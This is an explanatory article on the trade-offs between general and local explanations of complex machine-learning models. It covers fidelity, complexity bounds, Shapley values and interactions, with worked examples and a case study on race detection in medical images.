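# General versus particular explanations of complex machine-learning models

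## What makes an explanation of a model general or particular?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions and whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions on known examples are close to the recorded answers. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. The trained model is a function, usually written f, that takes an input x, such as a patient's age, symptoms and blood results, and returns an output f(x), such as a 30% risk of heart failure.

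Some models, such as a scoring sheet with five questions, are small enough for anyone to work through. Others have millions or billions of parameters, or features that interact in so many combinations that nobody can follow the computation, even if they can see every number. These are called complex models, or black boxes.

A particular (or local) explanation accounts for one prediction, or for the predictions on inputs close to one case. A general (or global) explanation has to hold for all or nearly all inputs. A doctor who wants to know why a model put one patient at high risk needs a particular explanation, while a regulator who wants to know how the model treats patients as a whole needs a general one. The two aims conflict, because a short general explanation leaves out patterns that matter for some patients, and a detailed particular one may not hold for the next patient.

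Philosophers of science often treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies this working definition to machine learning. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), who surveyed the formulas researchers use to judge explanations in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define an explanation more loosely as the information that passes from the model to the user. This definition includes lists of important features, sets of typical examples, and surrogates, which are simpler functions fitted to a complex model's outputs in order to explain it. For example, if a hospital trains a neural network and an analyst grows a six-branch decision tree that mimics its outputs, the tree is a surrogate. An analyst can compare a surrogate's predictions directly with the model's, but a list of important features makes no predictions,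 so it has to be tested indirectly, such as by blanking out a feature and observing how the model's output changes.

Räz also describes how narrowing a general question produces particular ones. Someone whom a model has refused a loan may ask simply why, why it refused rather than approved, or only which similar applications it would have approved. The narrower the question, the less of the model's behaviour is relevant. In principle, a complete general account makes all the particular ones superfluous, because anyone who knows f's output for every input can deduce the answer to any such question about a single case. In practice, Räz adds, some functions are too complex to grasp, so people use approximations or examine single cases instead.

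### Coverage, fidelity and complexity

Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation is meant to apply. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what the model does on those inputs. For a surrogate E, Subhash and colleagues give the standard measure, an average error:

error(E, f) = (1/|X|) · Σ L(f(x), E(x)), summed over all x in X

Here X is the set of inputs of interest, |X| is its size, and L is a loss, such as the absolute difference between the two outputs. A low error means high fidelity. The score means little unless X is specified, because the same surrogate can be exact on one set of patients and badly wrong on another.

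The choice of L depends on how the explanation will be used. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist looking for unknown protein interactions. The applicant will act on the list of features and needs it to be short and free of false entries. The scientist has time for a long list and can weed out false entries, but misses a discovery whenever the list omits a true one.

The formula also compares only outputs. A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs through a quite different computation, so high fidelity in this sense doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model computes. An explanation's depth is how much of the actual computation it describes, from a one-line reason to a full mechanism.

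Explanation complexity is the size of an explanation, such as its number of rules, features or tree nodes. Subhash and colleagues would prefer to define it as the mental effort an explanation requires of its reader, but they concede that the computable measures all measure size in some form. They also report that complexity and fidelity are often in tension.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two yes/no features, A and B, and the four possible groups of patients are equally common.

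| Model's risk | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| With A | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An additive summary gives each feature a fixed effect. It has the form c + a·A + b·B, where A and B are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Patients with A have an average risk of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, and patients without A have an average risk of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The same is true for B. A least-squares fit therefore sets both effects to zero, and the best additive summary is the constant 0.2. A has no effect on average, but it changes every patient's risk by 0.2, raising it in patients without B and lowering it in patients with B. When one feature's effect changes with the value of another, this is called an interaction.

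Other values of a, b and c can move the error between groups but do not reduce the average. In any additive summary, the outputs for "neither" and "both" have the same total as the outputs for "A only" and "B only". In the model those totals are 0.2 and 0.6, so the sizes of the summary's four errors must add up to at least 0.4, an average of at least 0.1 per group. For example, "start at 0.1 and add 0.2 for each feature" is exact for three groups but gives 0.5 for the fourth, whose risk is 0.1.

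The constant has two obvious rivals, a rule that covers only the patients with B and the full table.

| Explanation | Coverage | Average error where it applies | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is 0.2 | All patients | 0.1 | One number |
| In patients with B, A lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 | Half the patients | 0 | One rule |
| The full table | All patients | 0 | Four entries |

The rule removes the constant's error but covers only half the patients. The full table covers all of them but needs more entries. Someone who forgets the rule's limits and applies it to a patient without B will be wrong by 0.2, and will also think that A protects the patient when it actually raises their risk. A table with four entries is easy to use, but the number of entries doubles with each additional yes/no feature, reaching 1,048,576 at 20 features.

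Improving an explanation's coverage, fidelity or complexity usually makes one of the other two worse, but not always. In this example, the explanation "The risk is 0.3 for patients with exactly one of the two features and 0.1 for everyone else" covers all patients, is exact, and needs only two numbers. It works because the four risks follow a pattern that English can describe in a short phrase. If the risks had been 0.1, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.17, the phrase would not have described them. The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on the vocabulary its reader already has.

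An experiment in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) gives some evidence of the same trade-off. It used a network trained to recognise rotated handwritten digits, which had 92% accuracy on test images. Three methods each explained the network by picking six typical examples of each digit, so the explanations were equally complex. The examples picked by K-medoids were the most faithful, with an average loss of 0.04 between the digit in question and the network's output on them, against 0.70 for ProtoDash. They were also the least diverse, scoring 8.81 against 11.01 for ProtoDash. The third method, MMD, fell in between on both scores. A viewer who saw only the K-medoids examples of the digit 4 might conclude that a 4 has an open top and a thin stroke, but the network also accepts 4s with a closed top. The evidence is thin, since it comes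 from three methods and one data set, and diversity is only a stand-in for coverage.

### Three senses of "general"

People who ask for a general explanation may mean one with broad coverage. The full patient table is general in this sense because it accounts for every patient the model could be given.

An explanation can also be general because it holds across many models or tasks. Räz's example is why deep neural networks predict well on new data. Many have so many parameters relative to their training data that they might be expected to memorise the examples and fail on anything else, but they mostly don't. No satisfactory explanation exists yet. A good one would apply to both image and text networks, but it might not explain to a doctor why a network rated a particular patient as high risk.

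Finally, "general" can mean abstract, or containing little detail. "B reverses the effect of A" is an abstract statement about the patient model because it contains no numbers. It would also be true of a second hospital's model with risks of 0.15 and 0.4, although every entry in the first hospital's full table would be wrong for that model. Abstraction makes this explanation hold across models, but it doesn't always do so. The constant 0.2 has about as little detail as an explanation can have, and it does not fit the second hospital's model at all.

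Abstraction can also make an explanation cover more cases within one model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate around a single case, to explain one prediction of a decision tree that identifies the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten features of the writing. When they replaced exact measurements with ranges, the information that the features carried about the original data fell from 8.80 to 0.92, while the information they carried about the tree's predictions fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. Many different samples of writing then share one description, so the explanation becomes simpler and broader. Such scores are a rough guide at best. In another run, the researchers overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, and the information about the tree's predictions stayed high, at 0.51, but LIME's explanation was wrong because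 one of the lost features mattered for this case.

The usual distinction between global and local explanations depends only on how many inputs an explanation covers, not on how detailed it is. An explanation can cover every input in great detail, or cover a single input in one vague sentence.

### Two costs of simplicity

Simplifying can reduce either fidelity or predictive accuracy, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the hospital keeps its model and gives doctors the constant 0.2 as a summary. This is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training without changing the model. Every patient still gets a prediction of 0.1 or 0.3, so predictive accuracy stays the same. Fidelity is lower because the summary differs from the model's prediction by 0.1 for each patient.

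Now suppose the hospital scraps the model and predicts with the constant instead. The constant is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Its fidelity is perfect because the explanation and the model are the same thing. But every patient now gets a prediction of 0.2, so the doctors can no longer tell a patient at 0.3 from one at 0.1.

The constant is an equally unfaithful summary of the old model whatever the patients' true risks are, but how much accuracy is lost by using it depends on those risks. If the old model's risks were correct, the average squared error of the predictions, measured against what happens to the patients, rises from 0.15 to 0.16. The rise looks small because most of the error is due to chance, which no model could remove. If the interaction between A and B appeared in the training data only by chance, and the true risk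 is 0.2 for everybody, then the constant predicts better than the old model, with an error of 0.16 against 0.17.

Räz describes a dispute about these two drawbacks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to approximate explanations of black boxes because they are bound to be wrong, and recommends interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, instead. Räz worries that a replacement that predicts less well also departs from the facts, though from facts about the world rather than facts about the model. He agrees that people should prefer an interpretable model when it predicts as well as the black box, and he cites results suggesting that this is a realistic hope for tabular data.

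### Breadth and accuracy in the philosophy of science

Philosophers and scientists met the conflict earlier, in explanations of nature. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, split the goodness of an explanation into five dimensions:

- non-sensitivity: how well the explanation survives changes in background conditions
- cognitive salience: how easily people can grasp it
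- precision: how finely it specifies what it explains
- factual accuracy: how little it distorts or idealises
- degree of integration: how well it connects with wider knowledge

They hold that these dimensions are partly independent and often conflict. They judge an explanation's power by the range and importance of the questions it lets people answer about what would have happened had things been different. The constant 0.2 does badly on this test despite its full coverage, because it wrongly implies that nothing would happen to a patient who gained or lost feature A.

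Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, who brought these dimensions into machine learning, point out that the list omits fidelity. Philosophers assume that the explanations they compare are true, but a surrogate often only approximates the model, so its fidelity needs a separate measure. Saatsi (2022) draws a related distinction in *Explanatory Power* between a factive dimension, which concerns an explanation's relation to reality, and a pragmatic one, which concerns its use to people who want to understand. Räz finds the same two dimensions in explanations of models and thinks they are in tension. For example, the complete history of a prediction, with all the training data and every parameter, is entirely factual but impossible for anyone to grasp.

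The best-known statement of the conflict comes from ecology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) imagined a faithful one-to-one model of interacting species. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure, and its solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists, for instance, gave up generality to get exact, testable predictions for particular situations. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of a difference, such as which of two environments favours species with broader habits.

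Levins's account of what general models leave out fits machine learning closely. General models omit factors that have small effects, or that have large effects but only in rare cases. They leave the exact form of relationships vague. They also merge different causes into one quantity, from which the causes can't be recovered, just as the four patient groups can't be recovered from the average of 0.2. But Levins's generality is breadth across species and habitats, which is closer to an explanation that holds for many models than to one that covers all the inputs of a single model.

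Scholars disagree about whether the trade-off is necessary. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases generality, realism and precision cannot vary independently, which would make Levins's thesis false. In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Odenbaugh (2003) defends Levins against their arguments. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Rice (2025) complains that the debate has focused almost entirely on what models represent and has missed the trade-offs that practical limits force on modellers. The question is at least easier to test for trained models. Levins had no true equations of nature to compare his simplifications with, but anyone with access to f can run it on as many inputs as their computing resources allow and see where a short account of it fails.

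## Must a short explanation of a complex model be wrong somewhere?

A short explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere if "complex" means that no short program reproduces the model, but this is nearly true by definition. How often the explanation is wrong, and by how much, depends on the model, and it could be wrong on one input in a million or on a quarter of them. Researchers have recently published several theorems about this, and some are false as stated.

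### The complexity gap

Theorists can't use counts of rules or tree nodes to compare explanations that take different forms, so they use Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to all of them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Switching programming languages changes K(g) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. That difference is negligible for a huge model, but not for a one-sentence explanation. The size of a network's stored parameters gives only an upper limit on its complexity, because a one-line program may compute the same function as a network with millions of parameters. No algorithm can compute K(g) for every g.

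*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this measure to state a "complexity gap theorem". The theorem applies to a model f and an explanation g that, like a surrogate, gives an output for every input. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g differs from f on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. This proof works whenever K(g) is smaller than K(f), so the constant is unnecessary.

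K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest exact description of f, so any shorter description is inexact. The theorem gives no information about how inexact it is. Suppose a model with 20 yes/no features rates every patient as low risk except those with one combination of answers that follows no pattern. Naming this combination takes about 20 bits. The explanation "everyone is at low risk" leaves out those bits and is wrong for one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

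Rao derives a minimum for the explanation's largest error, which is the smallest distance between any of the model's outputs and a different possible output. For a yes/no model this distance is 1, which adds nothing to the claim that the explanation is wrong somewhere, but for a model that can output any number it is zero, because there are other numbers arbitrarily close to any output.

### How many mistakes?

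The missing quantity is the number of bits a description needs when it may contain some errors. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, provides this number. Rao mentions the connection but does not calculate the number for yes/no models.

Take the least orderly model possible, one in which a coin toss fixed the output for each of the N = 2^n combinations of n yes/no features. There are 2^N such functions. An explanation that may be wrong on a share e of the inputs is good enough for every function that differs from it on no more than that share. There are about 2^(N·H(e)) of these, where

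H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1−e)·log₂(1−e)

There are at most 2^k explanations of k bits, so together they can approximate at most about 2^(k + N·H(e)) functions. To approximate nearly all 2^N functions, k must be at least about N·(1 − H(e)).

| Agreement with a random function | Share of the full description needed | Bits needed with 20 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | almost none |
| 75% | 0.19 | 198,000 |
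| 90% | 0.53 | 557,000 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 964,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,048,576 |

An explanation that just says "always yes" is right about half the time, so 50% agreement requires almost no length. Higher agreement requires a much longer explanation, and even one of almost 200,000 bits is still wrong on a quarter of the inputs.

The full table for a majority vote over 20 yes/no features is just as long, but one sentence explains the vote exactly: "The answer is yes if more than ten of the features are yes." Like the risks of the four patient groups, its outputs follow a pattern that a short phrase can describe. Most functions have no such pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand of the functions on 20 yes/no features have an exact description more than ten bits shorter than their table.

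But training does not pick functions at random. The known values of a random function carry no information about its other values, so a model that predicts well on examples held back from training must have learned some regularity. Useful models lie somewhere between the coin tosses and the majority vote, and the theory doesn't determine where.

Rao also states a stronger theorem about random functions, that with high probability every explanation of up to roughly 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list the correct outputs for the first 60% of the inputs and, for all the rest, give whichever of the two outputs is more common among them. It would need about 0.6·2^n bits and be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs.

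The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly shows that any one explanation has a chance of at most exp(−2^n/8), or about 2^(−0.18·2^n), of matching a random function on three-quarters of the inputs. He then applies the union bound, multiplying this chance by the number of explanations, about 2^k. The product is small only while k stays below about 0.18·2^n. When k is 2^n − n, the product is far greater than 1, so the bound proves nothing. The theorem is sound if the smaller limit replaces Rao's, and its coefficient of 0.18 is very close to the 0.19 in the table.

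### Models with gradual outputs

Many features are numbers, and many models change their output gradually as those numbers change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. To explain such a model, Rao scales each of its d features to run from 0 to 1, cuts the input space into small cubes, and assigns each cube the model's output at its centre. With m cubes along each side, the error is at most L·√d/(2m). If L is 1 and the largest acceptable error is 0.05, a model with two features needs 15 cubes per side, or 225 in all, and a model with ten features needs 32 per side, or about 10^15.

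This upper limit is correct, but the matching lower limit is not. Rao claims that, for any L-Lipschitz model, every explanation of k bits has a largest error of at least order L·2^(−k/d). A model that always outputs 0.2 is a counterexample, since it is L-Lipschitz for every L and has a very short explanation with no error. In the proof, Rao treats L·r, the most that the output may change, as the amount it does change. Rao also assumes that a short explanation has only a limited number of different outputs, although "add the two features" has infinitely many.

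At best, then, the bound could hold for the worst function in the class. Even there it would be too weak to show, as Rao wants to, that the number of bits needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Solving the bound for k gives about d·log₂(L/δ) bits for an error of δ, which grows only in proportion to the number of features.

A better tool is metric entropy, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov studied in the 1950s. It is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed to have one within δ of every function in a class. For L-Lipschitz functions with bounded outputs, it grows like (L/δ)^d. To see why, suppose L is 1 and δ is 0.05. We can divide the space into 10^d cubes of side 0.1 and put a cone of height 0.05 in each, pointing either up or down, which gives 2^(10^d) possible functions. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cube, so no explanation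 can come closer than 0.05 to both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and at least one of these explanations must have about 10^d bits, which is 100 bits for two features and ten billion for ten.

In the worst case, a gradual model becomes exponentially harder to explain as the number of features grows, but a trained model may be nothing like the worst case. Rao is optimistic because real data often occupy only a small part of the input space. If patients' 1,000 measurements all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, and the explanation only has to be accurate on average for such patients, the exponent in the upper limit is 10 instead of 1,000.

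Narrowing the coverage further also helps. When the measure is the largest error, the best local explanation of a given size is at least as accurate near its case as the best general explanation of that size, because the general explanation can also be used there. Rao adds that an explanation for all inputs within a distance r of one case needs only about log(L·r/δ) bits. This kind of saving is real if r is no larger than δ/L, because the output then barely changes and one number is enough. He divides a larger neighbourhood into small pieces and counts the bits needed to state r, δ and L, but not the bits for the table of values for the pieces. If the formula held at any size, the neighbourhood could include the whole space, and the ten-feature functions with cones would have short general explanations, which they do not.

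In the ten-feature example, the local explanation needs just one number because it covers only a neighbourhood of radius 0.05, which fills about one four-trillionth of the space.

Rao also argues that regulators face a "trilemma", because no regulatory framework can have all three of unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error in those explanations. His proof assumes that the unavoidable error eventually stops being negligible as models become more complex. But a model can be made arbitrarily complex by adding patternless noise of up to 0.0001 to a one-line formula, and the formula still explains the model with negligible error.

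The proof also equates capability with Kolmogorov complexity. But a short program that searches every possible continuation would play perfect chess given enough time, and a table of coin tosses is extremely complex but useless. A weaker trilemma does hold. A rule that requires short and nearly exact explanations for every possible model can't be satisfied, because random functions are possible models. Whether it can be satisfied for the models that hospitals and banks use is an empirical question.

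### Adding the model's performance

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) takes into account how well the model does its job, which the complexity gap theorem does not. Its result also applies to any text explanation, while earlier impossibility results for feature attribution covered only methods that score individual features.

Let x be a prompt, y the right answer, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to this answer. The log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and rises as it gives that answer less probability. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Finally, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and its average over prompts and answers measures how complex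 the model's environment is. With all lengths in bits, and leaving aside a constant and terms of logarithmic size, they prove that

average log-perplexity + average length of the explanation ≥ average C(y|x)

The proof amounts to a way of sending y to someone who already has x. The sender first sends the explanation, from which the receiver calculates the model's probabilities. The sender then sends y in a code that gives probable answers short code words, which takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, the two messages work as a program that produces y from x, so their total length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic terms account for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

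For example, suppose the right answer to a prompt is a directory of 10,000 seven-digit telephone numbers that follow no pattern. The directory contains about 233,000 bits. If a model recites it perfectly and with certainty, the log-perplexity is zero, so a completely faithful explanation needs about 233,000 bits and is in effect the directory itself. The record recital of pi from memory, which Suzuki and Wang use to illustrate the limits of human memory, was 70,000 digits long and so contains the same amount of information. They also calculate that someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year, while a small language model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits.

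The inequality rules out a short and completely faithful explanation of a model that performs well in a sufficiently complex environment. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Their standard of faithfulness is so strict that an explanation fails it even if every probability it gives is correct to within 0.001. They leave the limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work.

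Their inequality does apply to a surrogate that makes its own predictions, because a description of the surrogate is a completely faithful explanation of it. If the description is 1,000 bits shorter than the average C(y|x), the surrogate's average log-perplexity must be at least about 1,000 bits. This limits how well a short explanation can stand in for the model across the whole environment, but a partial explanation can still answer a doctor's question about one patient.

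It is less clear how much the inequality requires in practice. Suzuki and Wang admit there is little hope of computing the average C(y|x) for a real environment. They hypothesize that language is complex enough for the limit to matter, and point out that programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived.

A more serious weakness is that the inequality never requires an explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer itself. A program can always just print the answer, so C(y|x) can exceed the length of y by no more than a constant. For a yes/no diagnosis the inequality requires almost nothing, and for a 500-word reply it requires at most about 500 words, which anyone can read. For ordinary models, it requires a long explanation only if x is a large batch of questions and y is the list of all their answers, so that one general explanation has to account for the whole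 batch.

Randomness in the answers doesn't lengthen the explanation either, because it raises the log-perplexity about as much as it raises the complexity. The explanation has to be long only when the model has learned a lot of arbitrary detail, as with the telephone directory.

Suzuki and Wang also show why the complexity of the environment's probability distribution, a more obvious measure, would not work. They start with a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another that takes a very long description to name. The new distribution is extremely complex, but a model that uses the old one still predicts almost as well as possible. The complexity gap theorem has the same weakness, because in both cases most of the complexity can come from details that hardly ever matter.

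### When a small tree is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, approach the problem from the other side and work out when a small decision tree can approximate a yes/no model. They fix a set of simple tests that the tree may use, such as whether one feature is above a threshold. They measure the tree by its depth, the largest number of tests it applies to any input. If the set of tests has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points the tests can sort in every possible way, then exactly one of the following is true:

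- For some distributions of data, trees built from these tests cannot get arbitrarily close to the model.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but the required accuracy alone sets no limit on the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if the necessary depth has a limit that depends only on the required accuracy, then it also has a constant limit. There are therefore no models for which the necessary depth rises slowly as the required accuracy rises.

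The main example is a ball in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a model might classify patients as healthy if two of their blood values, plotted as a point, fall inside a circle of radius 1. If a tree's tests can use only one of the two values, the tree cannot separate patients who differ only in the other. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but it needs more and more lines as the patients' points become concentrated near the edge.

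A short explanation can be wrong somewhere and still be right about every case that occurs. Suppose that no patient falls between radius 1 and radius 1.1. An octagon drawn around the circle fits inside this gap, so eight straight-line tests classify every patient exactly as the model does. The octagon still misclassifies some points, as the complexity gap theorem requires, but no patient is at any of them. A gap of only 0.01 would take 23 tests.

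The fixed depth need not be small, however, and a shallow tree can still be very wide. With 20 yes/no features, every model has an exact tree of depth 20, even the one built from coin tosses, because 20 tests are enough to check every feature. Such a tree can have over a million end points. Bressan and colleagues extend their result to other measures of size, but on a finite set of inputs the constant can always be as large as the full table. The tree that works may also change with the data, and Bressan and colleagues do not study how hard it is to find.

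The size of an exact decision tree depends at least as much on the tests it can use as on the model it explains. An exact tree for the majority vote over 20 yes-or-no features needs 352,716 end points if each test looks at one feature, but only two if a test can count the yes answers.

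## Which patterns do short general explanations leave out?

Short general explanations tend to leave out interactions between features, cues that are weak individually but strong together, and rules for special cases. Any of these can make up most of what a model does.

### Interactions

Statisticians separate interactions from the effects of single features with the functional ANOVA decomposition. It writes a model with d features as

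f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x)

The constant f₀ is the average output. Each main effect fᵢ depends on one feature, each pairwise term fᵢⱼ on two, and so on up to a term that depends on all of them. If the features are statistically independent, the first terms are

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average output over all inputs with that value of feature i. Each later term is an average with several features held fixed, minus the terms for every smaller subset of those features. The variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output, so each term accounts for a definite share of it. A model with 20 features has 20 main effects, 190 pairwise terms and over a million terms in total. A short explanation has room for the main effects and perhaps a few pairwise terms.

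In the earlier patient example, where the best additive summary was the constant 0.2, the pairwise term is +0.1 for patients with exactly one of the two features and −0.1 for everyone else. This interaction therefore explains all of the variance.

The same model can also be written as 0.1 + 0.2·A + 0.2·B − 0.4·A·B, which seems to give A and B large effects of their own. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) removes this ambiguity by requiring every interaction term to average to zero over each of its features, so that it contains nothing a simpler term could express.

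High-order interactions may be rare in practice. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the decomposition to continuous features that depend on one another. To test it, they trained a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees on each of six tabular data sets, on subjects such as bike rentals and diabetes. Main effects and pairwise terms together reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in the outputs of these 12 models. For five of the models, main effects alone reproduced 86% to 94%. The experiment was a proof of concept, and it covers only tables, where each feature has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

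A summary that explains most of the variance can also make large errors for some patients. Suppose half of all patients have A, 3% have B, and the two features occur independently. The model is the same as before, but A now has a main effect because it raises the risk for patients without B, who make up 97% of the total. The main effects explain 88% of the variance. But they give a risk of 0.29 for a patient with both features, when the model's output is 0.1, and 0.11 for a patient with B alone, when the output is 0.3. The summary is wrong by 0.19 for every patient with B, which is the kind of large but rare effect that Levins expected general models to omit. If B later becomes common, the summary will fail for many more patients even if the model stays the same.

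Many analysts summarise models with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To calculate it, a program reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change in the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. For a patient with A but not B, the output is 0.3, compared with an average of 0.2. Revealing A first leaves the expected output at 0.2, and revealing the absence of B then raises it to 0.3. In the other order, revealing A produces the whole increase. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 0.05.

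Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that Shapley values always divide interactions evenly in this way:

Shapley value of i = fᵢ + ½·(pairwise terms with i) + ⅓·(three-way terms with i) + …

If a model has only main effects, its Shapley values reproduce them exactly. The proof covers the common version of the method, which draws the unrevealed features from the data without regard to the revealed ones. In any other model, a feature's score mixes its own effect with its share of the interactions, and a reader can't work out the proportions from the scores for one case. A feature can even score zero while it takes part in several interactions that cancel out.

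For example, the additive model 0.2 + 0.1·A − 0.1·B gives the patient with A alone the same prediction (0.3) and the same scores (0.05 each) as the original model. But if this patient lost A and gained B, the additive model's prediction would fall to 0.1, while the original model's would stay at 0.3. Averaging the scores over many patients still doesn't show how A affects the original model's prediction. Among patients with A, the average score of A in that model is zero and its average size is 0.05, which shows only that A has an effect.

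Bordt and von Luxburg propose a series of longer explanations, called n-Shapley values, which list interactions of up to n features separately. The amount of data partly limits which interactions these explanations can capture. They tested the method on checkerboard functions, whose outputs alternate between 0 and 1 so that the only effect is one interaction of all the features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but with up to a million samples they could only detect a seven-way one, not estimate it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates contained simple effects that did not exist.

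A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very complex interactions in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the most similar past cases. Showing those cases can explain the prediction.

### Many weak cues

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question by a majority vote of 1,001 cues. Each cue is right 52% of the time, independently of the others. On average about 520.5 cues are right, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The vote is right when at least 501 cues are right, which happens about 90% of the time.

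A vote of any five cues is right only about 54% of the time and agrees with the full model about as often, so a "top five features" summary misses nearly all of what the model uses. Accuracy rises slowly as the list grows, to about 66% with 101 cues and about 80% with 441.

Tests that remove or change one feature at a time miss the pattern too. Reversing a single cue changes the vote's outcome in about 1% of cases, and without the "top five", the remaining 996 cues are still right about 90% of the time. An analyst could easily conclude that none of the cues matters.

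The voting rule is as short as the one for 20 features in the previous section. Only the list of cues is long, and people can't write it if they have no names for the cues.

### Race in medical images

Networks that recover patients' recorded race from medical images may be using cues of this kind. Radiologists generally believe that people can't identify race from such images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. They used nine data sets of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and also tested several of the networks on images from other hospitals.

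The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Networks trained to predict race from chest X-rays scored 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other sources. The researchers then tried to predict race from simpler information that might explain the result.

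| Information used | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these predicts nearly as well as the images. Removing the brightest areas, which include bone, left the AUC for chest X-rays at about 0.95. Networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. However, networks trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, though balancing a data set usually means discarding images, which could itself lower the score.

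Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal to any region or feature. But their results don't fit the voting example exactly. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as informative as the whole, whereas a vote among a ninth of the 1,001 cues would be right only about 66% of the time. The signal seems to repeat across the image. It could consist of many weak cues within each patch, or of one property that affects every patch, such as the way a machine processes brightness.

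Later research has made the second possibility more plausible but hasn't settled the matter. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that a network can identify race from only a histogram of the image's grey levels, which contains no information about shapes, and that the patient's position relative to the machine contributes a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the ability to identify race largely to such non-biological factors. However, Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still identify race when the images came from only one machine or one hospital.

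Other kinds of data give mixed results. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI, found that networks predicted race very accurately, mainly from fat under the skin and image artefacts, and that accuracy stayed high even after the heart was removed from the images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which contain no image artefacts. With ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found weaker predictions of race that did not carry over well between institutions, and attributed these predictions to known differences between the patient groups.

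A network's ability to learn race doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze it, and tested how well a new final layer could predict race from the network's internal features. The AUC was only 0.64 on images from the same source and 0.62 on images from a different source. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers used four racial and ethnic groups and took several steps known to reduce bias.

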